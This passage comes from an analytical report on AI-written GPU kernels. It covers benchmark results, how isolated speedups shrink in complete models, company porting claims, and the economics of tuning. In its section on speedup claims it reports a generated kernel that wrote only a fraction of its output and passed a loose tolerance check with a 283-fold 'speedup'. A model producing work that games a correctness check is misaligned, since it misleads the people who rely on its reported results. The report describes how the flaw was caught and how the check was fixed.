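| Speed relative to torch.compile | 3.06 | 2.29 |
| Speed relative to production kernel | 0.85 | 0.99 |

Claude Opus 4.7 falls further behind when results are weighted by production time because it did poorly on operations limited by arithmetic, which use most of that time. The measured speedup also depends heavily on the baseline, as the last two rows show. GPT-5.5's kernels are three times as fast as torch.compile, but on the typical operation they are slower than the code Alibaba already uses.

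The roofline shares are low partly because the agents had to write in FlyDSL, a kernel language that hardly appears in their training data. Judging by the ratios in the table, the production kernels also seem to reach only 10 to 15 percent of the roofline on a typical operation. Much of the gap to the roofline may be impossible to close, because on small inputs a chip can spend more time launching the work than doing it.

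Yang and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.7-Max a profiling loop and a library of reference kernels. Both models wrote kernels that beat the production kernels on all three operations tested, by 6 to 31 percent. However, the new kernels had to handle only one shape per operation, and the attention test used an unusual head dimension of 72, on which the general production kernel reached 36 percent of the roofline. Some of the gain therefore probably came from fitting the kernel to a single shape.

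### From the isolated kernel to the complete model

The Atrex-Bench timings come from a sandbox, and a kernel that is fast there can lose its advantage in a running model. *LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a convolution layer that an agent sped up substantially in isolation but that made the complete model slower. The isolated test started with the inputs in main memory. In the model, the previous layer had just produced them, so they were still in the cache. The original layer therefore ran faster than it had in the test, and the way the new layer read memory no longer helped.

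Zeng and colleagues describe two other ways a speedup can fail outside the test. A kernel that reads slightly past the end of its data may work in a test, where the neighbouring memory happens to be accessible, but crash in the full model. A kernel that speeds up attention while the model reads a prompt may give no speedup when the model generates one token at a time.

The LLM4LLM system runs the real model to choose which modules to optimize. For each phase, such as reading or generating, it divides a module's time by the phase's total time and weights the result by how often the phase occurs. It then installs each new kernel in the model and keeps it only if the whole job gets faster.

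Across ten language models, complete runs became on average 3.91 times as fast on the A100 and 6.98 times as fast on the H100. These averages are again measured against a slow baseline, PyTorch running operations one by one. The four transformer models averaged only about 2.2 and 2.5 times as fast, respectively. Mamba, a family of state-space models, had the largest gains, up to 33 times. The new kernels were faster than FlashAttention and the hand-written Mamba kernels in some settings and slower in others.

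Zeng and colleagues give no overall share of isolated gains that survived. Their A100 results allow a rough comparison:

| Module | Speedup of the module | Speedup of complete models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama attention, reading | 2.40 | 1.79–1.86 |
| Qwen3 attention, generating | 2.01 | 2.19–3.03 |
| Mamba-2 mixer, reading | 14.31 | 6.02–15.23 |
| RecurrentGemma recurrent unit | 6.85 | 1.24–1.83 |

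A complete model can speed up more than a given module within it, because the system may replace several modules. In the last row, most of the module's speedup disappeared in the complete model. Amdahl's law would explain this if the recurrent unit took between 23 and 53 percent of the original time and nothing else changed.

Tests that replace a single kernel give clearer evidence. *Kernel-Smith* (2026) describes an AI-written kernel for routing tokens in mixture-of-experts models, with a speedup of about 1.36 times in isolation. In full inference runs of DeepSeek-v3.2, it raised throughput by 1.85 to 3.00 percent. Amdahl's law predicts a gain of that size if the kernel accounts for 7 to 11 percent of the running time, so the full speedup may have carried over.

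*FlashInfer-Bench* (2026) tested three normalization kernels in a system serving an 8-billion-parameter model, and request time did not fall in proportion to kernel time. The kernels took 11.2, 16.0 and 24.7 microseconds in isolation, and the complete requests took 934, 939 and 1,055 milliseconds. If request time had risen linearly with kernel time between the fastest and slowest kernels, the middle kernel would have added about 43 milliseconds to the fastest request time, but it added only 5.

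Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, estimated the end-to-end gain for several kinds of models on an A100. They assumed that agents could not improve matrix multiplication, FlashAttention or convolution. In transformers, this left 8.9 to 16.8 percent of the running time for agents to work on. GPT-5.6 had beaten the fastest baseline on about 37 percent of KernelBench's single operations, with a median speedup of 1.235, which gives:

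> 16.8% × 0.37 × (1 − 1/1.235) ≈ 1.2% of the running time saved

In a recommendation model, agents could work on 58.2 percent of the time, and the projected saving was 8.6 percent.

The transformer estimate is probably too low for the best agents because it assumes no gain on the most heavily used kernels. The agent in *AVO* made attention 3 percent faster on average. The same speedup across 80 percent of the running time would cut the total by 2.3 percent, about twice the estimated saving from everything else.

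### What a speedup claim should state

A trustworthy speedup claim includes the hardware, the baseline, the input shapes, the numerical tolerance, the memory use and the effect on a complete job. The hardware description should include the chip's clock speed or power limit. The baseline should be the fastest code available, reported with its version and settings. Agarwal and colleagues compared each kernel with the fastest of three baselines.

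The input shapes should include some that the agent never saw, and they should be large enough to time reliably. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* fixed dozens of problems that had run for only microseconds on an H100, so briefly that the time spent launching a kernel could hide the difference between good and bad code. Enlarging the ReLU problem raised its running time from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

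A correctness check's tolerance has to suit the size of the correct outputs. Agarwal and colleagues found that an output of all zeros passed KernelBench's BF16 check on four of 60 problems. In one of them, softmax over rows of 393,216 numbers, the correct outputs averaged 0.0000025 and the check allowed an error of 0.01. A kernel that wrote only 0.3 percent of its output passed with a 283-fold speedup. They noticed it because no memory-limited operation could have sped up that much. They replaced the check with one that measures error relative to the output. Comparing results with the roofline also catches such cases with little effort.

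Memory use should be measured as the peak during the run, on complete models as well as single operations. GPT-5.5's kernels saved memory on 82 percent of KernelBench's single operations but on only 36 percent of its complete models.

Anyone claiming a speedup across many kernels should also say which type of average they used. On 100 KernelBench problems, one version of LLM4LLM had an arithmetic mean speedup of 22.2 times, a geometric mean of 2.7 and a median of 1.7. A few very large speedups account for most of the difference.

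The best evidence for the end-to-end effect is a timed run of the complete model with only the new kernel changed, along with that kernel's share of the original running time. When an agent retunes a kernel for new shapes or a new chip, the speedup should also be measured against the original untuned code. In the Fourier transform example, that gives a speedup of 2.95 instead of 12.8.

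## New accelerators: porting times and production gains

Companies that use AI-written kernels seldom publish the baselines, input shapes and tolerances needed to support a speedup claim. They do report results from using the kernels in large training runs and on new chips, which benchmarks can't provide. Most of these companies are selling the AI system, the chip or their own shares, and outsiders usually can't repeat their measurements.

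### One kernel in Gemini's training

*AlphaEvolve* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a coding agent built from two of Google's Gemini models. The models propose programs, automatic tests score them, and the models build on earlier programs kept in a database. Google reports that the agent found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication in Gemini into smaller pieces, which made the kernel 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. Google also says that tuning a kernel now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work.

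Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of how much training time the kernel took. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast saves 18.7 percent of its own time, so its share of the total was:

> 0.01 / (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 5.3% of training time

If Google meant that the kernel takes 23 percent less time, the kernel accounted for 4.3 percent of training time. Google probably also rounded the 1 percent reduction in training time, so the kernel's true share could be anywhere from about 3 to 8 percent. If the share was 5 percent, even an infinitely fast kernel would have cut training time by only 5 percent. A second 23 percent speedup would save about 0.8 percent of the original training time.

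A 1 percent saving is worth a lot of money to a company that trains models on Google's scale, but it matters much less for the pace of AI development. If effective compute for training grows tenfold a year, as Forethought estimates, a 1 percent saving equals about a day and a half of growth.

Google also reports a speedup of up to 32.5 percent for an implementation of FlashAttention. The agent achieved this by editing low-level GPU instructions that engineers normally leave to the compiler. The announcement doesn't name the chip or the version of FlashAttention. In it, Google mentions future savings from this kind of work, so the faster kernel may not have been in use yet.

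A year later, Google DeepMind's second *AlphaEvolve* post (2026) reviewed what the agent had achieved since. It reported no further speedup of a Gemini kernel. The achievements included a 20 percent cut in unnecessary database writes, help with designing Google's next chips, speedups for outside customers, and rules for managing cached data, which the agent found in two days instead of months. Google may have kept later kernel gains private, but if the agent had kept cutting Gemini's training time by a percent every few months, the post would have been an obvious place to mention it.

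### Claude on AMD's MI355X

In November 2026, Anthropic was about to go public. Its chief compute officer, Tom Brown, told investors in a video that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model had got Claude running on AMD's MI355X data-center GPUs in three days with "basically no human intervention". The model wrote or ported almost all of the kernels. Anthropic estimates that the same job used to take six to twelve months, and Brown said it had required dozens of engineers.

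Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs* compares the video with its footnotes and with the prospectus, and finds that the three days cover only prompt processing for one model, at "a useful level of performance". Anthropic hasn't said whether they also cover generating text, which depends more on memory bandwidth and often uses different kernels. It also hasn't said how fast the model runs on AMD's chips compared with NVIDIA's. Its chart shows the old and new methods both reaching "~100%" but doesn't show what that is a percentage of.

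The comparison with six to twelve months is also weak. Anthropic based that estimate on its experience with earlier chips, and it has not reported a parallel attempt by engineers to port the model to the MI355X by hand. The older projects probably included more work, since the prospectus describes many months of effort to bring a new platform into production. The factor of 60 to 120 obtained by dividing six to twelve months by three days compares different jobs, because the three days produced a first version of one part of one model. The prospectus gives no number, only the phrase "a fraction of the time".

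AMD's compiler and most of its kernels are open source (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026, *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*), so Claude probably also had a lot of working code to adapt.

Both companies stood to gain from a favorable account. Anthropic was selling shares, and AMD has committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

Even so, the claim is probably right about the direction and rough size of the change. If generating text, supporting other models and further tuning took ten times as long as the first three days, the whole job would still take about a month. By July 2026, Anthropic was also already using MI355X chips and had agreed to deploy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's next generation, according to SVDaily's *Anthropic to Deploy 2 Gigawatts of AMD GPUs* (2026). It probably wouldn't have planned on that scale if its software ran badly on AMD's chips, although AMD's promised investment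 makes the order weaker evidence.

A fast port can be worth more to a company than higher utilization, because it lets the company use chips it otherwise couldn't. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, from Tom's Hardware, quotes Anthropic as saying that demand for its models has consistently exceeded its supply of computing power. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, NVIDIA and AMD, but doesn't disclose how much of its computing runs on each. The benefit is smaller for the AI industry as a whole, because until AMD makes more chips, easier porting mainly changes which company uses them.

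### Meta's missing kernels

Meta's ad-ranking models run on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs and on MTIA, an accelerator Meta designed. *KernelEvolve* (2025), by a team at Meta, describes an AI system that writes kernels for all three. The team estimates that experts need two to eight weeks to optimize a kernel for one platform. New hardware arrives every 12 to 18 months and makes much of that work obsolete.

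The team tested its system on 160 standard PyTorch operators across three platforms, or 480 combinations. If each took two to eight weeks, ten experts would need roughly two to seven years to write them all. Many of the operators are simple and would take much less time, but a company with a few specialists could easily still be working on one generation of chips when the next arrives. In the lag model, faster tuning is worth the most in that situation.

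Some of the kernels matter even if they are slow. Ad-ranking models use more than 200 preprocessing operators, which do things like turn a list of page IDs into numbers the model can use. If one of these has no kernel for a new chip, Meta may have to postpone the model's launch on that chip or move the preprocessing to separate servers. For one model on MTIA, the 99th-percentile response time was 97 milliseconds with separate servers, compared with 61 when the program sending the request did the preprocessing.

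KernelEvolve picks a promising kernel from a graph of earlier attempts, uses a language model to change it, and scores the result by its speed relative to code from PyTorch's compiler. Incorrect kernels score zero. Because MTIA is proprietary, the language models' training did not cover it. The team therefore wrote down the chip's constraints, along with advice and code samples, and KernelEvolve looks up the relevant parts before each attempt.

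The team reports that the system produced correct kernels for all 480 combinations and cut development time from weeks to hours. On tasks from Meta's own models, its kernels ran 1.25 to 17 times as fast as PyTorch baselines. Two fused kernels for ranking models ran 4.0 and 2.5 times as fast. The largest speedup was for the backward pass of a normalization step on MTIA, and it may be mostly due to poor standard code for a young chip.

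### Complete models on AMD GPUs

In August 2025, the first version of GEAK, AMD's kernel-writing agent, wrote correct code for 19 of 30 kernels that experts had already written, and its kernels averaged 0.92 times the experts' speed, according to Tom's Hardware. AMD's *GEAK v4* (2026) describes a redesigned version meant to speed up the complete system serving a model.

The new version of GEAK first measures where a running server spends its time. It multiplies each kernel's share of GPU time by the expected speedup and starts with the kernels that score highest. It tries easier changes, such as different server settings, before rewriting any code. A separate agent then repeats every speed measurement in a clean copy of the project, and GEAK keeps a new kernel only if the whole server gets faster.

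AMD's own tests show large gains in the tokens the server produces per second. The last column of the table gives the smallest share of the original running time that the changed code could have taken, calculated with Amdahl's law. If the share had been smaller, even cutting that code's running time to zero wouldn't have produced the gain.

| Model | GPU | Gain in output | Smallest possible share of running time |
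|---|---|---|---|
| DSV4 Pro, FP4 | MI355 | 108% | 52% |
| Qwen3-14B, FP8 | MI300X | 96% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, FP8 | MI300X | 60% | 38% |
| MiniMax-M3, MXFP8 | MI355X | 42% | 30% |
| Kimi K2.6, 4-bit integers | MI300 | 25% | 20% |

(For DSV4 Pro, AMD lists two gains for two different replacements, 47 and 108 percent, and the table gives the larger one.)

Google's kernel took about 5 percent of Gemini's training time, and experts had probably already done a lot of work on it. On the AMD servers, slow code took up at least a fifth of the running time, and sometimes half or more. For both Qwen models, GEAK replaced a matrix multiplication written in Triton with a version built with other AMD tools. An engineer who knew the alternatives might have made the same switch.

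The MiniMax example is closer to real porting work. The original attention kernel handled tokens in blocks of 128, which works on many chips but doesn't suit AMD's matrix units. GEAK split the blocks into smaller tiles. It also had the kernel use ordinary arithmetic when the model had only one query to process, because a matrix instruction would have been mostly wasted. AMD says the model's accuracy on a mathematics test hardly changed.

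GEAK also sped up a set of kernels that AMD describes as already tuned by an average of 1.33 times, compared with 1.09 times for Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent. The agent in *AVO* averaged only 3 percent over FlashAttention-4 on the B200, so AMD's tuned kernels probably had more room for improvement than NVIDIA's best. With longer runs, the average speedup rose from 1.30 times after 47 minutes to 1.51 times after 104 minutes, with no sign yet of leveling off. AMD cautions that its results are specific to the workloads it tested.

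### Trainium kernels against the chip's limits

The speedups from Google, Meta and AMD don't show how much faster the kernels could still get. *AccelOpt*, by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, measures this on Trainium, Amazon's AI accelerator. The researchers, from Stanford, the University of Toronto and Amazon, collected 14 kernels from real language-model workloads and estimated the highest speed the hardware could reach on each.

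| Chip | Average share of peak before | After | Factor left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium 1 | 49% | 61% | 1.6 |
| Trainium 2 | 45% | 59% | 1.7 |

The last column comes from the averages, so it is only a rough guide to individual kernels.

Trainium is a good test because programmers have published few tuning recipes for it, and the researchers gave their system none. One agent proposes a change, a second writes the code, and a third summarizes what made a kernel faster or slower so that later rounds can use it. In one example, a kernel transposed the same block of data 16 times inside a loop. Compilers have fixed this kind of repetition for decades, but here an agent had to find it and move the step outside the loop.

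The stored lessons made the search cheaper but did little to improve the best kernels when the system tried enough candidates. With open models, the system matched Claude Sonnet 4's results on Trainium 1 at one twenty-sixth of the cost. Agents can therefore make progress on an unfamiliar chip without much expert help or an expensive model.

They still ended at about 60 percent of peak on both chips, well below the 71 to 77 percent that experts reached with FlashAttention in comparable settings. The operations differ, however. The language models tested also date from 2025, so newer ones might do better.

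The benchmark's starting kernels also seem to have lost little performance on the newer chip, with average utilization only four percentage points lower on Trainium 2 than on Trainium 1. By contrast, FlashAttention-2 lost about half its utilization between the A100 and the H100. So a new chip generation doesn't always create a large gap for agents to close.

### Agents need chips to test on

An agent can write a kernel in minutes, but it needs the chip to find out whether the kernel works and how fast it runs. Access to chips has become a bottleneck at AMD, according to Shan and colleagues. An engineer working on software that spreads a model across several servers used to need a couple of servers for testing. Now each engineer can run dozens of agents at once, all of which need GPUs.

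AMD planned to add about 8,000 GPUs for internal development in the second half of 2026. Shan and colleagues expected that even then, AMD would have less than a tenth of the capacity in NVIDIA's long-term development clusters. They say that cluster problems had already caused AMD to miss one deadline for automated testing. AMD also missed its July target for nightly tests of open-source serving software on the MI455X, its next chip.

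Companies can get more out of their existing test hardware, as Amazon did when it stopped its agents from holding GPUs while they compiled code. Simulators could replace some of the tests on software that spans several servers. But a new chip is hardest to get in its first months, when its kernels need the most work, and a company short of computing power has to take test chips from other uses. Better language models alone probably can't eliminate the lag.

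### Faster ports, unknown utilization

Google, Meta and Anthropic all report large savings of time, but they say much less about how good the resulting kernels are:

| Company | Task | Time by hand | Time with AI | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Tuning a kernel | Weeks | Days | 23% faster than before, for one Gemini kernel |
| Meta | Writing and tuning a kernel | 2–8 weeks | Hours | 1.25–17 times PyTorch |
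| Anthropic | Prompt processing for one model on the MI355X | 6–12 months (estimate) | About 3 days | "A useful level" |

Any one of these claims could be exaggerated, but together they are strong evidence that AI has shortened the lag, because they come from different companies and cover different chips and tasks. They are also consistent with the tests whose methods were published, such as the one in which the *AVO* agent adapted an attention kernel in half an hour.

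The last column gives no share of peak for any of the three, though that share matters as much as the porting time. Suppose two companies each have the same chip for two years. At the first, an AI system ports the code immediately, but the code stays at 35 percent utilization. At the second, the chip sits idle for a year while engineers write code that then runs at 70 percent. Both companies get the same amount of computation from the chip. If the engineers needed only six months, the second company would get 50 percent more than the first.

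In practice, agents would keep tuning after the first working version. In July, Anthropic said its model's performance on the MI355X was still improving, but it hasn't reported the final level. Of the systems described here, only AccelOpt has a published result relative to the hardware limit, for 14 kernels on Trainium.

### What the 2027 chips could show

Anthropic expects its first chips from AMD's MI450 series, which includes the MI455X, in the first half of 2027. Shan and colleagues report that the MI455X has a completely different instruction set from the MI355X and needs different kernels. If Claude also ported Anthropic's models to it in a few days, the first port would look much less like a special case.

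The test may be easier than it sounds, because Shan and colleagues describe the new instruction set as a clone of the one in NVIDIA's H100 generation. Agents could borrow from years of published H100 code. At an AMD event in July, Philippe Tillet of OpenAI said that after the company received its first racks of the new chips, one engineer confirmed within a few days that everything worked. He meant that the software ran, which is much easier to achieve than running near the hardware limit. Outsiders could judge utilization only if Anthropic published its share of peak performance for both prompt processing and text generation, soon after the port and again some months later.

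Shan and colleagues say that the instruction set of Rubin, NVIDIA's next generation, is very similar to Blackwell's. Many kernels written for the B200 may therefore run on Rubin with few changes. If they also run close to Rubin's performance limits, agents will have much less to gain there than they did on the B200.

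## Kernels that nobody has tuned

NVIDIA and the largest AI companies will tune the most heavily used Rubin kernels whether or not agents help them. Most kernels don't get expert tuning because each is used too little to repay the cost. An agent that costs tens of dollars instead of thousands makes more of these kernels worth tuning.

### When tuning pays

Tuning a kernel saves money if:

> cost of tuning < GPU hours × price per hour × fraction of time saved

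The GPU hours are those the job will still run before a new chip or model makes the kernel obsolete. The fraction is of the whole job, not just the kernel.

The table gives the break-even point at an illustrative price of $2 per GPU hour. The second row adds half a day of an engineer's time, at $150 an hour, to check the agent's kernel.

| Who tunes | Cost | GPU hours to break even, 20% saved | GPU hours to break even, 1% saved |
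|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | $20 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Agent, with an engineer's check | $620 | 1,550 | 31,000 |
| Engineer | $10,000 | 25,000 | 500,000 |

A cluster of 1,000 GPUs takes about a day to run for a total of 25,000 GPU-hours, while a single GPU takes almost three years. Expert time therefore goes to code that runs on thousands of chips. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) estimates that leading AI companies spend around five engineer-years optimizing inference for each model architecture. At $150 an hour, that work costs about $1.5 million. A 20 percent saving on 10,000 GPUs would recover that amount in 16 days.

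METR also found that tuning a KernelBench problem with an agent using o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, paid for itself after an average of 27 hours of use on an H100. The baseline was plain PyTorch, which small research groups often use but large companies don't. METR suggested that AI-written kernels could help projects that spend only hundreds of dollars on computing, since a human expert often costs thousands of dollars per kernel.

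Human tuning gets expensive once the easy gains are gone. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that each 1 percent of speedup took roughly 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. At $2 per GPU hour, a 1 percent speedup would have to be applied to 125,000 GPU hours of work to save that much. The estimate covers changes to the training method as well as to kernels, and METR considers it very uncertain.

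Arch Robison, a compiler developer, made a similar economic argument in *Impact of Economics on Compiler Optimization* in 2001. He wrote that many interesting optimizations benefit too few users to justify their cost in a general-purpose compiler, and that custom compilers cost too much to write. An agent that tunes one program for one user avoids this problem because the optimization doesn't have to be useful to anyone else.

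### Speedups on neglected code

When tuning takes little effort, it also becomes worthwhile to write several kernels instead of one. In a language model's matrix multiplications, the model fixes one dimension and the number of tokens being processed sets the other, so a general kernel has to handle many sizes. *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation* (Li, Khudia and Jin) describes a system at Databricks, a data and AI company, that writes kernels for particular sizes instead.

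Databricks claims that its kernels for the model Qwen 3.5 122B ran 1.8 to 5.2 times as fast on the B200 as the best available in vLLM. In the one example it documents in detail, a Gated DeltaNet kernel for generating text went from 0.025 to 0.018 milliseconds, and its best speedup at any size was 1.6 times, below the claimed range. That version is safe only for a batch of four and one set of dimensions. Databricks gives no speedup for the complete model.

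Google DeepMind claims larger speedups for AlphaEvolve's customers. It says that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformer models, and that Schrödinger, which makes software for drug and materials research, sped up both training and inference roughly fourfold for models that predict the forces between atoms. It gives no baseline for either claim. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by only 1 percent, so the customers' code probably had far more room for improvement.

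The Klarna result is not purely a kernel gain, though. Google Cloud quotes Klarna's engineers as saying that the system tried nearly 6,000 programs over three weeks and found "deep architectural rewrites". Model quality also improved, which suggests that the model itself changed. InfoQ (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory uses AlphaEvolve to write GPU kernels for scientific computing on its Frontier supercomputer, but gives no speedups. Scientific computing is another field with few kernel experts per program.

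Apple's chips are a neglected target too, because fewer people know how to write kernels in Metal, Apple's GPU programming system. Gimlet Labs' *Speeding up PyTorch inference on Apple devices with AI-generated Metal kernels* describes eight language models' attempts at 215 KernelBench problems on an M4 Max. The company, which works on kernel generation, first announced an average speedup of 1.87 times over PyTorch running operations one by one. On the corrected version of the benchmark, which has larger inputs, the average speedup fell to about 1.22 times.

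One of Gimlet Labs' showcase results was a 4.65-fold speedup for a Mamba-2 model. The published code contains Metal kernels but never runs them, using ordinary PyTorch functions instead. If Gimlet Labs timed this version, the speedup came from rearranging PyTorch operations. That may still be useful to someone with slow code, but it is weak evidence that the AI model behind the code could write good Metal kernels.

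*FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test that compares agents with the kernels production software already uses. Five agents optimized 133 operations from 11 models on the B200. Four of them achieved average speedups of 1.6 to 6.6 times on individual kernels, depending on the type of task. In complete models, the average speedups for all five ranged from 0.96 to 1.25 times.

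The gains were largest outside mainstream language models. The best results were speedups of 2.2 times for YOLOv10, which detects objects in images; 1.7 times for OpenFold3, which predicts protein structures; and 1.5 times for GLA, a form of linear attention. Language-model serving stayed within 6 percent of the existing speed.

Checking and fixing the kernels could use up much of the money saved on writing them. Only 22 of 110 attempts to install an agent's winning kernels in a complete model worked correctly without changes. The most common problems were conflicts with PyTorch's compiler and crashes on input shapes that tests of the kernels alone had not covered. Assuming half a day of checking may be optimistic for code with few users.

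### Kernels that span several GPUs

Expertise is even scarcer for kernels that combine computing with communication between GPUs. Together AI's *ParallelKernelBench* (2026) tests language models on 87 such problems from real software. Each problem starts with a PyTorch program that uses NCCL, NVIDIA's standard communication library. The model has to replace it with a kernel that moves data directly over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs in a server.

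| Model | Correct, one attempt | Correct and faster | Correct, three attempts | Correct and faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28 | 22 | 36 | 27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 12 | 30 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20 | 12 | 31 | 20 |

The best model solved under a third of the problems in one attempt. When Gemini 3 Pro could compile, test and revise its code, it solved 35 problems and stopped improving after about 20 rounds. The stronger models mostly wrote kernels that compiled but either returned wrong results or hung because the GPUs were waiting for one another.

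Given three attempts, GPT-5.5 solved 8 of the 12 problems that split a long text among GPUs, but only 2 of the 17 that split a layer's matrices. Together AI attributes the successes to patterns common in open-source code. That can't be the whole explanation, since splitting matrices is also common.

Some of the successful kernels were for jobs with no optimized public version, such as a step in NVIDIA's software for reinforcement learning. Others still had plenty of room for improvement. In one test that combined a matrix multiplication with an exchange of data, the time fell from 320.6 to 87.9 microseconds, still far above the theoretical minimum of 4.99. A job that small probably can't get close to the minimum, but closing even part of the gap would be a large gain.

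Together AI ran these tests in or before June 2026. Working without help, GPT-6 Astra has since written single-GPU kernels that run about twice as fast as those of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the scores may already be out of date.

### New architectures against tuned rivals

Slow kernels take up researchers' time as well as raising GPU bills. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the hypothetical case of a new attention mechanism that could improve efficiency by 30 percent but whose PyTorch prototype runs five times slower than ordinary attention. Its inventor would have to spend weeks writing kernels to find out whether the idea works in practice.

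Suppose the new mechanism needs 30 percent less arithmetic and ordinary attention runs at 70 percent utilization. The new mechanism is faster once its kernel exceeds 49 percent utilization, which a good but imperfect kernel could reach. The prototype in the example would run at about 10 percent, so a researcher who timed only the prototype would reject a better design.

Sara Hooker named the wider problem in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She argued that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, and that researchers need better ways to measure what they lose by settling for what they have. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that the focus on transformers might be holding back text diffusion, which generates text by gradually refining it.

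Nobody seems to have counted how often slow code has led researchers to abandon a good idea. Such a count would be hard because researchers seldom publish designs they gave up on. It is easier to estimate how much slow code has held back the designs that survived. Oliaro and colleagues reimplemented 47 architectures and compared each new version with the architecture's usual software on the H200 and B200.

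On the H200, their versions of Mamba-2, Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear had 0.99 to 1.07 times the throughput of vLLM, which supports all three. Their versions of GLA and RWKV-7 had 1.34 times the throughput of the research library normally used to run them. Part of that difference probably comes from better batching and other serving features rather than kernels. Still, anyone who compared the five designs using their usual software would have underrated the speed of GLA and RWKV-7 by about a quarter. Agents then sped up the complete GLA model by a further factor of up to 1.5 on the B200.

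This handicap is much smaller than the fivefold one in the Stanford example, but it applies to designs that already have dedicated libraries. A new design that exists only as a PyTorch prototype could be much further behind.

However, researchers can judge an idea's quality even when its code is slow. They can train two small models on the same text and compare their losses, or count arithmetic operations. Poor kernels are more likely to keep a promising design out of a large training run than to hide its quality. A company won't pay for several times as many GPU hours based only on an operation count.

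Automated tuning can't remove the part of the lottery that comes from the chip. If a design needs few matrix multiplications, even a perfect kernel leaves most of an accelerator's arithmetic capacity idle. Faster kernel writing would give new designs a fairer test on existing chips, but those chips would still be better suited to designs built around large matrices.

### Backlog and flow

Agents can clear the existing backlog of slow kernels only once, but new operations, chips, formats and input sizes keep creating more tuning work. People who expect a one-off gain tend to be thinking of the backlog, while those who expect a recurring gain tend to be thinking of the new work.

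The backlog of distinct operations may be small. Oliaro and colleagues found that the code for their 47 architectures could run 472 of the 499 architectures in Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used model library. Only five needed a new operation. The benchmark contains 337 kernel tasks below the level of complete models. Claude Code, one of the agents tested, averaged 8.8 hours per operation, so it would need about 3,000 agent-hours for all 337. A hundred agents in parallel could finish in about 30 hours, if they had enough GPUs for testing.

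That estimate covers one chip and one tuned version of each operation. Running the 11 test models produced 87,700 distinct combinations of operation, settings and input shape, or about 660 for each of the 133 operations. A company that wanted a separate kernel for every combination, as in the Databricks approach, would have far more kernels to tune, although most combinations probably run too rarely to justify tuning, even by an agent.

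The figure of five new operations is little help in estimating how often new architectures need new operations, because Oliaro and colleagues chose their 47 architectures in 2026 to cover the operations of as many existing models as possible. To measure that rate, someone would have to freeze the list and count the architectures released over the following year that it failed to cover.

There is better evidence that new chips create new tuning work. *KernelFoundry* (2026) describes a test in which a system tuned kernels separately for two Intel GPUs, then ran each set on both. About 70 percent of the kernels were faster on the GPU they were tuned for than their counterparts tuned for the other. The average speedup was 1.54x on the integrated GPU and 1.11x on the larger, separate one.

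New number formats have a similar effect. Between March and July 2026, vLLM's developers made OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which uses the MXFP4 format, 2.8 times as fast on the B200 but only 4 percent faster on the older H200. Across 13 models, the median gain was 7 percent on the B200 and 3 percent on the H200. Updates can also undo earlier work. One large Qwen model lost 13 to 17 percent of its throughput over the same period.

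To see how the two combine, suppose a company has 1,000 untuned kernels and adds 200 a year. Engineers who could tune 100 a year would fall further behind, while agents that could tune 2,200 would clear the backlog in six months. After that, the agents would have only 200 new kernels a year to tune, so successful tuning runs would drop by about 90 percent. The agents would still keep new code from running slowly, but average utilization would stop rising.

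### How much compute the long tail uses

The value of optimizing the long tail of kernels depends on its share of total computing, which nobody appears to have measured. The closest evidence is the share of individual models' running time that Agarwal and colleagues considered open to optimization by agents. The last column of the table shows how much faster the whole job would be if that part took no time.

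| Job | Share of time | Highest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 70-billion-parameter language model, inference | 8.9% | 1.10 |
| 14-billion-parameter language model, inference | 16.8% | 1.20 |
| 14-billion-parameter language model, training | 16.1% | 1.19 |
| Recommendation model, training | 41.9% | 1.72 |
| Image classifier, training | 55.3% | 2.24 |
| Recommendation model, inference | 58.2% | 2.39 |

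The share was lower for the larger language model because its matrix multiplications took up more of the time. Agents that work only on neglected kernels may therefore produce the smallest gains on the models that use the most computing.

A large share in this table can come from one kernel rather than a long tail. In the recommendation model, a single kernel that looks up and adds stored vectors took 37.4 percent of inference time. Across 12 recommendation kernels, GPT-5.6 beat the best baseline on five, with a median speedup of 1.55 times. Its largest speedup, 6.9 times, came from replacing eight separate table lookups with one kernel.

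If engineers break even at $10,000 in savings and already tune every kernel that would save at least that much, each kernel that only an agent can profitably tune saves less. A company that spends $1 billion a year on computing would need more than 1,000 such kernels a year to save 1 percent. The total savings could be larger where there are too few engineers to tune even the kernels that would be profitable for them, as seems to be the case for some of Meta's chips.

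Research code is the biggest unknown. Most of Anthropic's computing goes to research and development, according to its IPO filing. Large training runs on well-tuned kernels may account for much of that, with the rest going to experiments on code that few people will run again. Anthropic hasn't published the split.

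## What each view implies for sustained acceleration

Without that split, outsiders can't tell how much kernel speedups accelerate Anthropic's research. The largest possible gain from tuning is easier to estimate, because utilization can't exceed 100 percent. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use kernels as their example of an improvement with a low ceiling, and point out that some other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may continue to do so.

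### The most that tuning could add

Suppose the code in a training run averages 40 percent utilization, which is an illustrative figure. Perfect code would get 2.5 times as much computation from the same chips. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Forethought estimates, that gain is equivalent to:

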